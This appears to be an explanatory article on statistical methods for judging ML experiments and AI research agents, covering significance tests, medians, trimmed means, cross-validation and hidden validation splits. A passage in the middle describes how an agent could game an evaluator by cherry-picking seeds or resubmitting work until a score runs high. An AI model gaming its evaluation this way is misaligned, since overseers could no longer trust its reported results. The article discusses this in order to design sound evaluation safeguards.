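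Since the final loss varies from run to run, a program that is slightly too fast could reach 3.28 by luck. The early-2025 rules in *modded nanogpt* therefore require enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28. With a t-test, the average of four runs must be 2.3 standard deviations below the target, but the average of 31 runs only needs to be 0.44 below. Contestants who add runs until p drops below 0.01 are peeking, which raises the true error rate above 1%.

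The test shows that a program reaches the target, but it doesn't show whether a particular change made the program faster. If the current record averages well below the 3.28 target, a competitor can shorten the record's training slightly, add a useless component and still pass. djdumpling's entry added an adjustable gate to the model's attention layers and cut the training schedule by 30 steps. To learn whether the gate made the cut possible, someone would have to run the shorter schedule without it.

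When a change only speeds up the computation, the loss test mainly checks that it didn't break anything. One early record came just from upgrading the software library PyTorch. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level GPU code, a claim that depends on accurate timing.

Prime Intellect's agents worked on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and requires results to clear a noise threshold. In about 10,000 runs, they lowered the count from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. The threshold excluded at least one lucky result. Claude reran a promising variant, judged it "a lottery" and could not get it past the threshold. But the threshold did not keep useless parts out of successful entries. In a thorough round of pruning, Claude removed harmful components and retuned some settings,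 which improved its record by about 20 steps.

A single run would be a much weaker check. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran the unchanged code of a similar benchmark 693 times. The study estimated that a one-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements, even if it required a gain of at least 64 training steps.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest tests the improvement over the current leader. Its guide to *record submissions* requires a gain of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss), with statistical evidence at p < 0.01, so a contestant can't pass just because the leader's score left some slack. But a real gain of 0.002 nats doesn't qualify by itself, which encourages contestants to bundle several changes, and a bundle can again hide useless parts.

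### The second-seed check in *AutoScientists*

*AutoScientists* checks every change against the incumbent during the search. It accepts a gain above 2σ at once and a smaller gain only if a second seed also beats the incumbent. It estimates σ from the pairs of scores that these second runs produce, so it needs no separate calibration runs.

The check needs at most two runs, but it is lenient. If the incumbent's recorded score is accurate, the check accepts a true gain of σ 73% of the time, but it also accepts 26% of worthless changes. That may be a reasonable trade-off during a search, when missing a good idea is a serious loss, but the check is too weak to establish that any one change works.

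In the 75-experiment session, three of the seven accepted changes had measured gains of only 0.4σ to 0.6σ. According to the session report, each small refinement was confirmed on multiple seeds, but two runs cannot reliably distinguish an effect of that size from zero. The second runs do provide weak evidence that at least some of the small gains were real. Five changes with gains below 2σ passed the second run, and the report lists only one that failed it. If all six had been worthless, each would have had at least a 50% chance of failing, and the chance of one failure or none would be at most 11%.

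In another session, the system started from a tuned program and accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which only remeasured the old program. The total gain of 0.0047 bits per byte is still about five to seven times σ, depending on which of the paper's two estimates is used. Rerunning the first and last programs would show how much of the gain is real.

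## When is the median of several runs better than the mean or the best?

The mean works well when the noise is roughly normal, but it gives a broken run as much weight as a sound one. If one run accidentally trains on the test answers and gets near-perfect accuracy, the mean can make an ordinary candidate look like a breakthrough. The median limits the influence of such a run, but it is usually less precise than the mean and can hide real failures.

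### Five runs, one of them broken

Suppose a candidate's five runs score 71.8, 70.2, 99.7, 72.4 and 70.9, and the run that scored 99.7 is broken. The four working runs average 71.3.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest score | 99.7 |
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by five | 77.0 |
| Median | Middle score after sorting | 71.8 |
| Trimmed mean | Mean after dropping an equal number of scores from each end, here one | 71.7 |
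| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Mean of the middle half, after dropping the lowest and highest quarters | 71.7 |
| Median of means | Median of the averages of several blocks of runs | 71.0 |

A quarter of five scores is 1.25, so software that rounds down drops one score from each end, and the IQM equals the trimmed mean. For the median of means, the blocks are the first two runs, the next two, and the last one, with averages of 71.0, 86.05 and 70.9. Other blocks would give a different answer, so the loop should choose the blocks before it reads any scores.

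If the incumbent's true score is 73, a loop that uses the mean or the maximum replaces it with this candidate, even though all four working runs scored below 73. With any of the other summaries, the loop keeps the incumbent.

### How many broken runs can a summary withstand?

The *breakdown point* of a summary is the smallest share of scores that can move it arbitrarily far when changed. Changing a single score can move the mean that far, however many runs there are. The median of five scores withstands up to two bad ones, while the trimmed mean in the table withstands only one. A median of means withstands bad scores as long as fewer than half of its blocks contain any.

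Broken runs still shift the median somewhat. If one of five runs is hugely inflated, the median is the third-lowest of the four sound scores, which averages 0.30σ above the true quality when the noise is normal. If two are inflated, the median is the highest of the three sound scores, which averages 0.85σ too high.

Suppose each run is independently inflated with probability p. The median of five is then inflated if three, four or five runs are. There are ten ways to choose which three runs are inflated, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

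10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.1, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.9%.

| Chance that a run is inflated | Median of five inflated | At least one of five runs inflated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

The last column is the chance that the maximum is inflated and the mean distorted. Above p = 0.5, the median of five is more likely to be inflated than a single run.

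If each candidate has a 0.9% chance of an inflated median, a search over 100 candidates has a 58% chance of producing at least one, and that candidate will probably win. With nine runs per candidate, the chance of at least one inflated median falls to about 9%. These figures assume that runs break independently, but a bug in the shared scoring code would affect every run.

### What does the median cost?

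The median uses only the order of most scores, so it discards information that the mean uses. The table shows how many runs each summary needs to be as precise as the mean of 100 runs. These are large-sample figures for symmetric noise. The second row uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the earlier heavy-tailed example.

| Noise | Mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 120 | 157 |
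| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 51 | 62 |

With normal noise and many runs, the median needs about 57% more runs than the mean for the same precision, because its variance approaches (π/2)σ²/k for k runs, compared with σ²/k for the mean. The difference is smaller with few runs. The median of five has a standard deviation of 0.54σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean, so it needs about 43% more runs. Dropping the highest and lowest of five scores and averaging the rest needs only about 14% more. This trimmed mean is therefore a good compromise when at most one run is likely to fail.

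If the noise is skewed, the median and the mean approach different values as the number of runs grows. A method that usually scores 80 but occasionally scores 95 has a median near 80 and a higher mean. The mean is the right target if a team cares about average performance over many uses, and the median is right if it wants to know what a typical run will give.

The median of means estimates the true mean while limiting the effect of extreme scores. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) show in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that, with b blocks of m runs each, the estimate is more than 2σ/√m from the true mean with probability at most e^(−b/8).

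The proof first uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that a block average, which has a standard deviation of σ/√m, is more than two standard deviations from the true mean at most a quarter of the time. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the block averages are, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that this becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of blocks grows.

The guarantee requires independent runs from the same distribution with finite variance σ², but the noise doesn't have to be normal. To accept an error probability of δ, the team needs 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up. With n runs in total, the error is then at most about σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

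The median of means is of little use to a loop with five runs per candidate. Reducing the error probability δ to 5% takes 24 blocks, or 48 runs with two in each block, and the error bound is still 1.41σ. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the plain mean of 48 runs is within 0.65σ of the true mean with the same probability. The median of means has the tighter guarantee only when δ is below about 0.6%. When δ is one in a million, its bound is about 21σ/√n, compared with 1,000σ/√n for the mean. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) describes a modified version that has nearly optimal constants but needs stronger assumptions about the noise.

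### Medians do not stop lucky winners

If 100 candidates are equally good and each gets five runs, the highest median is on average about 1.3σ too high. The highest mean is 1.1σ too high, because the mean is more precise when the noise is normal. A loop therefore needs fresh confirmation runs whichever summary it uses. Using medians also makes it slightly harder to find the best candidate. If the true effects have a spread of τ = 0.5σ, the candidate with the highest median has an average true gain of 0.86σ, compared with 0.93σ for the one with the highest mean.

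Agents can also still gain from resubmitting the same work. An agent that submits it ten times and keeps the best median of five runs gains about 0.8σ. This is roughly half the 1.54σ it would gain with single runs, but the evaluator has to do 50 runs instead of ten.

The gain is much larger if the agent chooses the seeds. It could try 100 seeds in private and submit the five that scored highest. If each seed reproduces its score, the median of the five is the third-highest of 100 scores, about 1.9σ above the work's true quality. None of the five runs is broken, so no robust summary can correct for this. The evaluator needs to draw the seeds itself, after the agent has submitted the work.

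The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring unchanged files that are resubmitted. It can *cache* the score and return the old result, which saves compute and removes any gain from resubmitting, but leaves a lucky first score on the leaderboard. It can instead *pool* the runs, adding each new batch to the earlier ones and taking the median of all the runs. Pooling gradually corrects the score, and after ten batches of five runs the pooled median has a standard deviation of only 0.18σ. However, an agent that sees the pooled score can still gain roughly 0.2σ by stopping when the score is high.

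*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these safeguards to grade agents that speed up small numerical programs. The judge keeps two secret seeds, one for the test inputs that agents can score themselves on while they work and one for the final grading. It times the old and new programs repeatedly on each input and divides the old program's median runtime by the new one's. A difference counts only if a rank test, which compares the order of the runtimes instead of their sizes, gives p < 0.1. The judge caches results where the agents cannot see them to speed up grading.

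These medians reduce timing noise but not the variation caused by luck in the agent's search. In 20 identical attempts at one program, an agent's results ranged from about half the original speed to 100 times the original speed. Timing any one of the resulting programs more times would not show how well the agent usually does. Budanaz and colleagues estimate that, with one attempt on each of 40 programs, the smallest difference in speed they can detect is a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

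### What can a good median hide?

The median discards low scores as well as high ones, so it can hide failed runs. Suppose a training method scores 91.8, 91.2 and 90.9 in three runs but falls to 10.0, the level of random guessing, in the other two. Its median is 90.9, which beats a method that scores 89.5 every time. But the first method's mean is only 58.8, and its trimmed mean is 64.0.

The median of five runs would often look excellent even if the method sometimes collapses. If a method collapses in 40% of its runs, there is a 68% chance that at most two of the five runs collapse, which leaves the median looking excellent. If it collapses in 20% of runs, the chance is 94%.

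A similar case appears in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains language models to do machine-learning research. On CIFAR-10, a test of classifying small images, two of the trained models each produced a valid solution in two of three runs. Both had a mean accuracy of 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.577, which fits scores of 1, 1 and 0. The median would be 1, hiding the failed run. Perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also suspicious, since the one valid run from an untrained 14-billion-parameter model works out at about 0.73. If a scoring fault produced the two perfect scores, the median would reproduce the false score.

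The first version of the program-optimisation benchmark described in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent three runs per task and reported the run with the median reward, scoring failures as zero. An agent that fails independently in 20% of its runs would get zero on about 10% of tasks, while one that fails in 60% would get zero on about 65%. The median therefore understates how often fairly reliable agents fail and slightly overstates how often unreliable ones do.

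Version 1.1 instead scores a single run per task and averages over 32 tasks. Liu and colleagues measured how much this average varies by giving two agents extra runs. The standard deviations were 2.5 and 4.4 points, while rescoring the same finished programs moved the average by only about 1.5 points. They conclude that one run cannot rank agents that are a few points apart.

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) used the mean in *AIRS-Bench*. They ran each research agent at least ten times on each of 20 machine-learning tasks, counted failed runs as zero, and reported the share of valid submissions separately. The mean suits their agents, which produced valid submissions less than 60% of the time. If an agent failed in more than half of its runs on a task, its median score would be zero, however good the successful runs were.

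Failures need a separate count whenever they matter to the method's users. *1GC-7RC* (2026), another benchmark of research agents, reports the mean of five runs, the best run and the number of valid runs. On its first task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a valid result in only three of five runs. If the two failures counted as zero, the median would be the lowest of its three successful scores.

The spread is also worth reporting when agents are hard to rank. *InferenceBench* (2026) compares 15 agents that configure language models to answer requests faster. In 29 of 60 combinations of agent and scenario, the agent's position moved by roughly two quartiles or more across three seeds, which a median alone would not show.

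If one failure could cause serious harm, the worst run matters more than any average. Jain and Linares therefore say that a docking controller must meet its safety requirements on every seed. But a controller that fails 10% of the time would still pass all ten tests in a set of ten 35% of the time. Ten passes in ten tests are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

### When does the best run count?

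The best run is a fair measure if the user can make several attempts, recognise the best result and keep it. For example, a company that wants a faster program can ask an agent for three versions, check that they work and use the fastest. The reported speed should still come from fresh timings of the chosen version.

When the goal is to measure the agent itself, scoring it by its best run favors agents whose results vary more. With normal noise, the best of five runs averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A method with a mean of 80.0 and a standard deviation of 2 will therefore reach 82.3 on average, ranking above a better method with a mean of 80.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which will reach only 81.1.

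*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and surrounding program three times on each of 65 tasks. Counting only the best of the three attempts on each task raised the overall mean score from 34.8 to 53.7. With Claude Code as the surrounding program, the model Qwen averaged 39.4 and DeepSeek 23.4, a gap of 16 points. Counting only the best attempts narrowed the gap to about 10 points, because DeepSeek's results varied more.

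Anyone designing a loop that generates ideas has to decide whether to evaluate one program or the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for each of four machine-learning ideas. In the main experiment, which covered 18 data-classification tasks, they chose an idea by its average over five programs and kept that idea's best program. On separate test data, the kept programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 accuracy points under two ways of running the agents, while new programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. A few tasks account for much of the difference, which was close to zero on the typical task.

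Choosing ideas by the best of three programs instead of the mean of three made no clear difference. It was 0.14 points better in one setting and 0.12 worse in the other, and both confidence intervals included zero. This is only weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because every selection rule tested found the best idea on 7 of the 18 tasks in the first setting and 10 in the second, so those tasks could not show a difference. The comparison did not include medians.

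### Medians across tasks

The median has other weaknesses when it is used to combine scores from different tasks in a benchmark. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied this with five algorithms that learn 26 Atari games from two to three hours of play. Papers usually averaged three to five runs per game and reported the median of these averages across games, because a huge score on one game could dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and repeatedly drew smaller samples of those runs to see how much the published figures could vary.

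The median across games was very noisy, with substantial uncertainty even after 50 runs per game. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs. An algorithm could also score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median.

The median score across games can also be biased. Suppose an algorithm's true scores on three games are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.1. The measured median will nearly always be the higher of the two noisy scores around 0.4, so it averages about 0.46. More runs per game would reduce this bias, but more games would not necessarily remove it. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average advantage over a competitor.

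Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, the IQM drops 32 of the 130 scores from each end and averages the remaining 66. It is less sensitive than the mean to a few huge scores, and it needs far fewer runs than the median across games to detect a given improvement. They also recommend confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples the runs within each game. These intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three.

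The IQM can hide failures as well. It ignores the lowest quarter of scores, so an algorithm could get much worse on its hardest games without changing the IQM. To show such failures, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. They also propose the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human performance.

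The algorithm CURL had appeared better than an older one, DER, partly because CURL's developers used a scoring procedure that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes robust summaries and interval estimates as recommended practice since that work. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests game-playing agents on modified Atari games, uses the IQM with bootstrap intervals as its main measure. It first averages the scores across each game's modified versions, so that games with more versions do not count for more. This averaging can hide a collapse on one version before the IQM is calculated.

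## What does cross-validation check, and what happens when agents run their own?

Repeated runs and medians reduce the effect of luck in training, but the runs usually all use the same training examples and the same validation set. If that validation set happens to suit one candidate, ten more seeds will produce ten more inflated scores. Cross-validation changes which examples train the model and which ones score it, so it addresses the choice of data, which Bouthillier and colleagues found to be the largest source of noise in their experiments.

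### How the procedure works

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled photographs. *Five-fold cross-validation* goes like this:

1. Shuffle the photographs and divide them into five *folds* of 200.
2. Train a model on folds 2 to 5 and score it on fold 1.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds left out, starting from an untrained model each time.
4. Average the five scores.

If the scores are 89.0%, 91.5%, 90.0%, 92.0% and 88.5%, the average is 90.2%. Each photograph is used to score exactly one model, which did not train on it. With a single validation set of 200 photographs, the choice of photographs alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Scoring on all 1,000 reduces this to about 0.9 points.

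Cross-validation requires the team to train five models instead of one. Each model learns from only 800 photographs, so the average slightly understates how well the same method would do with all 1,000. The team also has to repeat any step that learns from the labels, such as picking the most useful features, separately within each set of training folds. If the team picks the features beforehand using all the labels, the left-out fold influences the model it is meant to test.

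*Repeated* cross-validation runs the whole procedure perhaps ten times in all, reshuffling the data each time, and averages all 50 scores. This removes most of the effect of chance in how the data were split, but not in which 1,000 photographs the team collected, because every repeat uses the same ones.

*Nested* cross-validation is for a team that also uses the scores to choose between candidates. It puts one cross-validation inside another:

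1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run the whole search on the remaining data, using an inner cross-validation to score each candidate.
3. Train the winning candidate on all of the remaining data and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the scores.

The outer folds never influence the choice of winner, so their average has no selection bias. The search may pick a different winner for each outer fold. This is acceptable because the average measures the search and training together. But with 20 candidates and five folds at each level, the procedure takes 505 training runs.

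For an AI agent, the search is the entire session, so nested cross-validation with five outer folds would require five sessions. If each session ran for 24 hours, this would take five days on the same machine. The agent would also have to start each session without its notes from the others, since those notes could contain lessons from the data now held out for testing.

### Groups and time order

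Random folds work when the examples are independent. Suppose the 1,000 photographs are medical scans, ten from each of 100 patients. Random folds would put scans of the same patient on both sides of nearly every split, and a model could score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. *Grouped* cross-validation keeps all of a patient's scans in one fold. The score will usually be lower, but it better estimates how the model will do on new patients. It is also noisier than a score from 1,000 independent scans, because ten scans of one patient hold less information than one scan from each of ten patients.

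For forecasts, random folds let the model train on data from after the test period. With a *time-ordered* split, the model trains on January to June and is tested on July, then trains on January to July and is tested on August, and so on. If the label takes 30 days to become known, such as whether a customer cancels within 30 days, the team also needs a 30-day gap between training and test data.

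The folds should match how the team will use the model. A hospital that will only see the same 100 patients could reasonably use random folds. Two competent people can therefore choose different splits for the same data and get scores several points apart, which matters when agents choose their own splits.

### What the average estimates

After five-fold cross-validation, the final model is usually a sixth one, trained on all the data. The five scores describe how well models produced by the same training procedure tend to perform when trained on datasets like this one, and none of them measures the final model itself.

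Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) distinguished two error rates in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* One is a fitted model's error rate on new data, which depends on the training examples it happened to get. The other is the fitting procedure's average error rate over all the training sets it might have received. They found that cross-validation estimates this average better than it estimates the fitted model's own error. For ordinary linear regression with normal noise, they proved that the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error, given the training inputs. The score therefore can't show whether this particular model turned out better or worse than usual.

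This suits an experiment loop that compares recipes. It is less useful to a team that will deploy one particular trained model.

### Why the usual error bar is too small

The five fold scores are related because the models share most of their training data, and the fold that tests one model is used to train all the others. Any two training sets have three-quarters of their examples in common with five folds, and eight-ninths with ten. Dividing the scores' standard deviation of 1.52 points by √5 gives a standard error of 0.68 points, but this calculation assumes that the scores are independent.

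If v is the variance of one fold's score and c is the covariance between two of them, the average of k folds has variance

v/k + ((k − 1)/k) · c

This is the earlier formula for correlated runs, with c in place of ρσ². The usual calculation divides the observed variance between folds by k, which gives (v − c)/k on average. When c is positive, this is too low by c, because an error shared by all the folds shifts their scores together and does not change the differences between them.

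In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004), Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can fix this for every kind of data, because the true mean score, μ, is also unknown. A squared fold score averages v + μ², and the product of two different fold scores averages c + μ². The team needs v with weight 1/k and c with weight (k − 1)/k. These weights add up to one, so combining the squares and products this way also adds μ², and a single cross-validation provides no separate estimate of μ² to subtract.

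A team can still make an assumption about the correlation. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, assumed that it equals the share of the data in each test set. If s is the standard deviation of J scores, their corrected standard error is

s · √(1/J + test size/training size)

For ten folds, the standard error is s · √(1/10 + 1/9), which is 1.45 times the usual value. In the five-fold example, it rises from 0.68 to 1.02 points.

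The correction can change a decision. Suppose a candidate beats the incumbent by an average of 1.0 point over ten folds, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The usual standard error is 0.47, so the gain is 2.1 standard errors and passes a one-sided 5% test, which requires 1.83. The corrected standard error is 0.69, so the gain is only 1.45 standard errors and fails the test.

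Repeated cross-validation makes the mistake worse. With ten repeats, treating the 100 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.15. The corrected standard error is 0.52, about 3.5 times as large, and reshuffling the same data more times could not bring it below 0.50.

Nadeau and Bengio derived their correction for repeated random splits into training and test sets, where two test sets can overlap. Test sets in k-fold cross-validation never overlap, so the correction is only a rule of thumb, but it is still a safer default than assuming independence.

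### Overfitting the cross-validation score

A cross-validation score averages over many examples but is still noisy, so picking the candidate with the best score causes the same selection bias as picking the best single run. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that as a search adjusts more settings more finely, the cross-validation error can keep falling after the error on new data has started to rise. The paper compares a classifier that has one adjustable width for all its input features with a version that has a separate width for each. The second version is identical to the first when all its widths are equal, so with a perfect search it would never do worse. But after tuning, it often did worse on test data, because the extra settings gave the search more ways to fit the noise in the score.

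They also warned about comparisons in which a team tunes on all the data and then reports the best cross-validation score. The resulting bias can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

An inflated score does not necessarily mean that the search made a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the harm separately. *Overtuning* is the amount by which the final incumbent is worse on new data than the best incumbent the search had along the way. For example, suppose a search has three incumbents in turn:

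| Incumbent | Validation error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Second | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Third | 10.5% | 12.1% |

The third incumbent's validation-test gap is 1.6 points, but the overtuning is only 0.3 points, which is how much better the test score would have been had the search stopped at the second incumbent. The search still ended with a better test score than it started with.

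Schneider and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of earlier searches and found that overtuning was common but usually mild. But in about 10% of cases, the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. These conventional searches chose from fixed lists of settings. An agent that can rewrite the code has more ways to overfit the score, though it may also have more ways to make real improvements.

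### Leaving out one agent at a time

Cross-validation can also leave out things other than training examples. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used it to shorten benchmarks for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The aim was to find a small set of tasks on which agents would score nearly the same as on the full benchmark.

The researchers had results from nine agents on 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. They removed one agent and chose a subset of tasks on which the other eight agents' scores followed the same pattern as on the full set. They then compared the removed agent's score on the subset with its score on all 295 tasks. They repeated this for each agent, then used all nine to choose the final subset of 50 tasks. The cross-validation therefore tested nine other subsets and describes how well the selection method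 works, as Bates and colleagues' result would suggest. The researchers did not compare scores on the final subset with scores on the full benchmark for any agent outside the nine.

With 50 tasks, the average error was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 for random subsets balanced by difficulty. But the results for other subset sizes make that figure look lucky:

| Tasks in the subset | Average error for the left-out agent |
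|---|---|
| 32 | 4.50 points |
| 49 | 4.36 points |
| 50 | 2.16 points |
| 51 | 4.21 points |

There is no reason why a subset of 50 tasks should be twice as accurate as one of 49 or 51. A typical subset of about this size probably has an error closer to 4 points, which would be little better than random selection. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the smallest size at which the ranking of the agents stayed almost the same, and required the two neighbouring sizes to pass the same test. They did not choose 50 for its low error. Checking the neighbouring sizes is a sensible guard against choosing one that did well by chance, although all three checks used the same nine agents. The subsets reproduced the ranking better than the scores, with correlations of at least 0.967 at all three sizes.

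The team settled on its selection method after several rounds of leave-one-agent-out tests on the same nine agents, so the reported errors come from data used to choose the method. A nested design would have set some agents aside until the method was final.

The seven sets of results for another benchmark, CUA-World, included the model GPT-5.4 twice, once through Microsoft's Azure service. When one of these two sets was left out, the data still contained a near-copy of the agent to be predicted. A grouped split would remove both together. A time-ordered split, which uses older agents to predict newer ones, would be even closer to how people use a benchmark.

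### When agents design their own validation

People chose the folds in these examples, but research agents often have to choose their own. MLE-bench, a widely used test of such agents, consists of past contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The agent gets labelled training data and must predict the hidden labels of a test set. It chooses how to check its own work, tries many solutions, and submits the one it rates highest.

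Agents often choose their final solution poorly. In *AI research agents for machine learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared the agents' choices with those of an imaginary *oracle* that picks the solution with the highest test score. The oracle's choices would have raised the share of attempts that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to a later paper by Hambardzumyan and colleagues.

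The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better validation could add at the final choice. No real method could recover all of them, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly luck, which no validation score could predict.

Scoring each solution on its own validation split creates two further problems. The first is added noise in comparisons between solutions. If two solutions are both 90% accurate and each is scored on a different set of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If they are scored on the same 1,000 examples, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of the examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 points.

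Systematic differences between splits can do more damage than random ones. One solution might use folds grouped by patient and score 84%, while a slightly worse one uses random folds and scores 91%. A loop that compares these numbers will keep the worse solution because its test was easier. Over many rounds, the loop will tend to accumulate solutions whose validation overstates their performance. Cross-validation by the agent does not prevent this, because two five-fold averages may not be comparable if their folds were built differently.

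### Fixed hidden splits in AIRA2

Hambardzumyan and colleagues control validation themselves instead of leaving it to the agent. They use the two hidden tenths of the data described earlier, one to guide the search and one to choose which solution to submit. They draw both at random before the search starts and use the same two for every solution and every repeat of the experiment. The agent trains on the other 80% and sees each solution's score on the first tenth, but not that tenth's labels.

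Scoring runs in a separate container, so the agent's code never computes its own score. The agent also cannot retrain on the hidden fifth of the data before submitting, which puts it at some disadvantage against agents that train on all of it.

The agents that chose and scored their own splits used methods such as five-fold cross-validation. The table repeats the average percentiles given earlier for the 30 MLE-bench contests and adds the three-hour results and the standard errors (in parentheses).

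| Validation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own splits and scores | 43.4 (3.8) | 56.8 (4.2) | 56.3 (4.3) |
| Fixed hidden splits | 59.9 (3.6) | 71.8 (3.5) | 76.0 (3.4) |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. An uneven number of runs per contest may explain the discrepancy. The medal rates for the system with hidden splits are all fractions of 90 runs, as expected from three runs on each of 30 contests. For the version without hidden splits, all nine medal rates are fractions of 101 runs, which cannot divide evenly among 30 contests. Averaging over those runs would give some contests more weight than others, so the result could easily differ by a point or two from an average over contests.

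The discrepancy between the text and the table does not affect the main conclusion. If the two sets of runs are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so even the smaller figures are 2.4 and 3.4 standard errors from zero. Hidden splits and outside scoring together almost certainly helped this system, but the uncertainty about how much they helped is far larger than the discrepancy.

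The difference was already 16.5 points after three hours. This is surprising because Hambardzumyan and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to prevent a decline during long searches, in which agents peak early and then get worse. Without hidden splits, the average changed by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, far less than its standard error, and the share of runs with a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Performance was roughly flat over that period, with no clear decline. Most of the benefit must therefore come from avoiding problems that arise early, such as faulty scoring code or a bad choice among the first few solutions.

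### Was it noise or memorisation?

Earlier work had attributed the decline to overfitting, meaning that the search had gradually fitted its solutions to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noise in the evaluation caused it. In their runs with hidden splits, test results kept improving for 72 hours even when the final solution was chosen by its score on the same 10% of the data that guided the search. Overfitting to that 10% should have made these results steadily worse as the search went on. Choosing by the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference.

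This is good evidence that a fixed hidden set survived three days of searching on eight GPUs. It is weaker evidence about why the agents with their own splits did badly, because the two versions of the system differ in at least four ways:

| | Agent's own validation | Fixed hidden splits |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that score a solution | Can change from one solution to the next | The same for every solution |
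| Labels of those examples | Visible to the agent | Hidden |
| Scoring code | Written by the agent | Outside the agent's control |
| Final choice | By the score that guided the search | By a separate hidden set |

Only the last difference was tested separately, and it had little effect. The other three changed together. An agent that can see the validation labels can fit them directly, for instance by tuning a cut-off until the score peaks or by accidentally training on those examples. Hiding the labels would prevent this kind of overfitting, so we would expect the improvement under either explanation. Faulty scoring code is a third possibility, since Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug that gave a solution a perfect score regardless of its predictions.

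Two more versions of the experiment would help separate the causes. In one, the system would keep the labels hidden and score the solutions itself but draw a new split for each one. If that made the results much worse, changing splits would be a major cause. In the other, the system would fix the split and score the solutions but let the agent see the labels. If that made the results worse, the agent would probably be fitting the labels.

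Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not claim that overfitting is impossible, and expect that it may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### Finding a good solution and recognising it

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured how much poor choices of solution hurt results under several kinds of search. The language model GLM 5.2 had 24 hours and one GPU for each of 29 MLE-bench contests. The *selection gap* is the difference in percentile between the oracle's choice and the solution with the best validation score reported by the agent.

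| How the search works | Submitted solution | Oracle's choice | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Each session improves the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Each session improves the best-scoring solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Sessions balance high scores against little-tried solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
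| Every session starts from scratch | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

In the first and last rows, one continuous session and many independent ones found almost equally good solutions, at 71.2 and 71.0. But the solutions the continuous session submitted ranked about five points higher, so nearly all of its advantage came from better choices about which solutions to submit.

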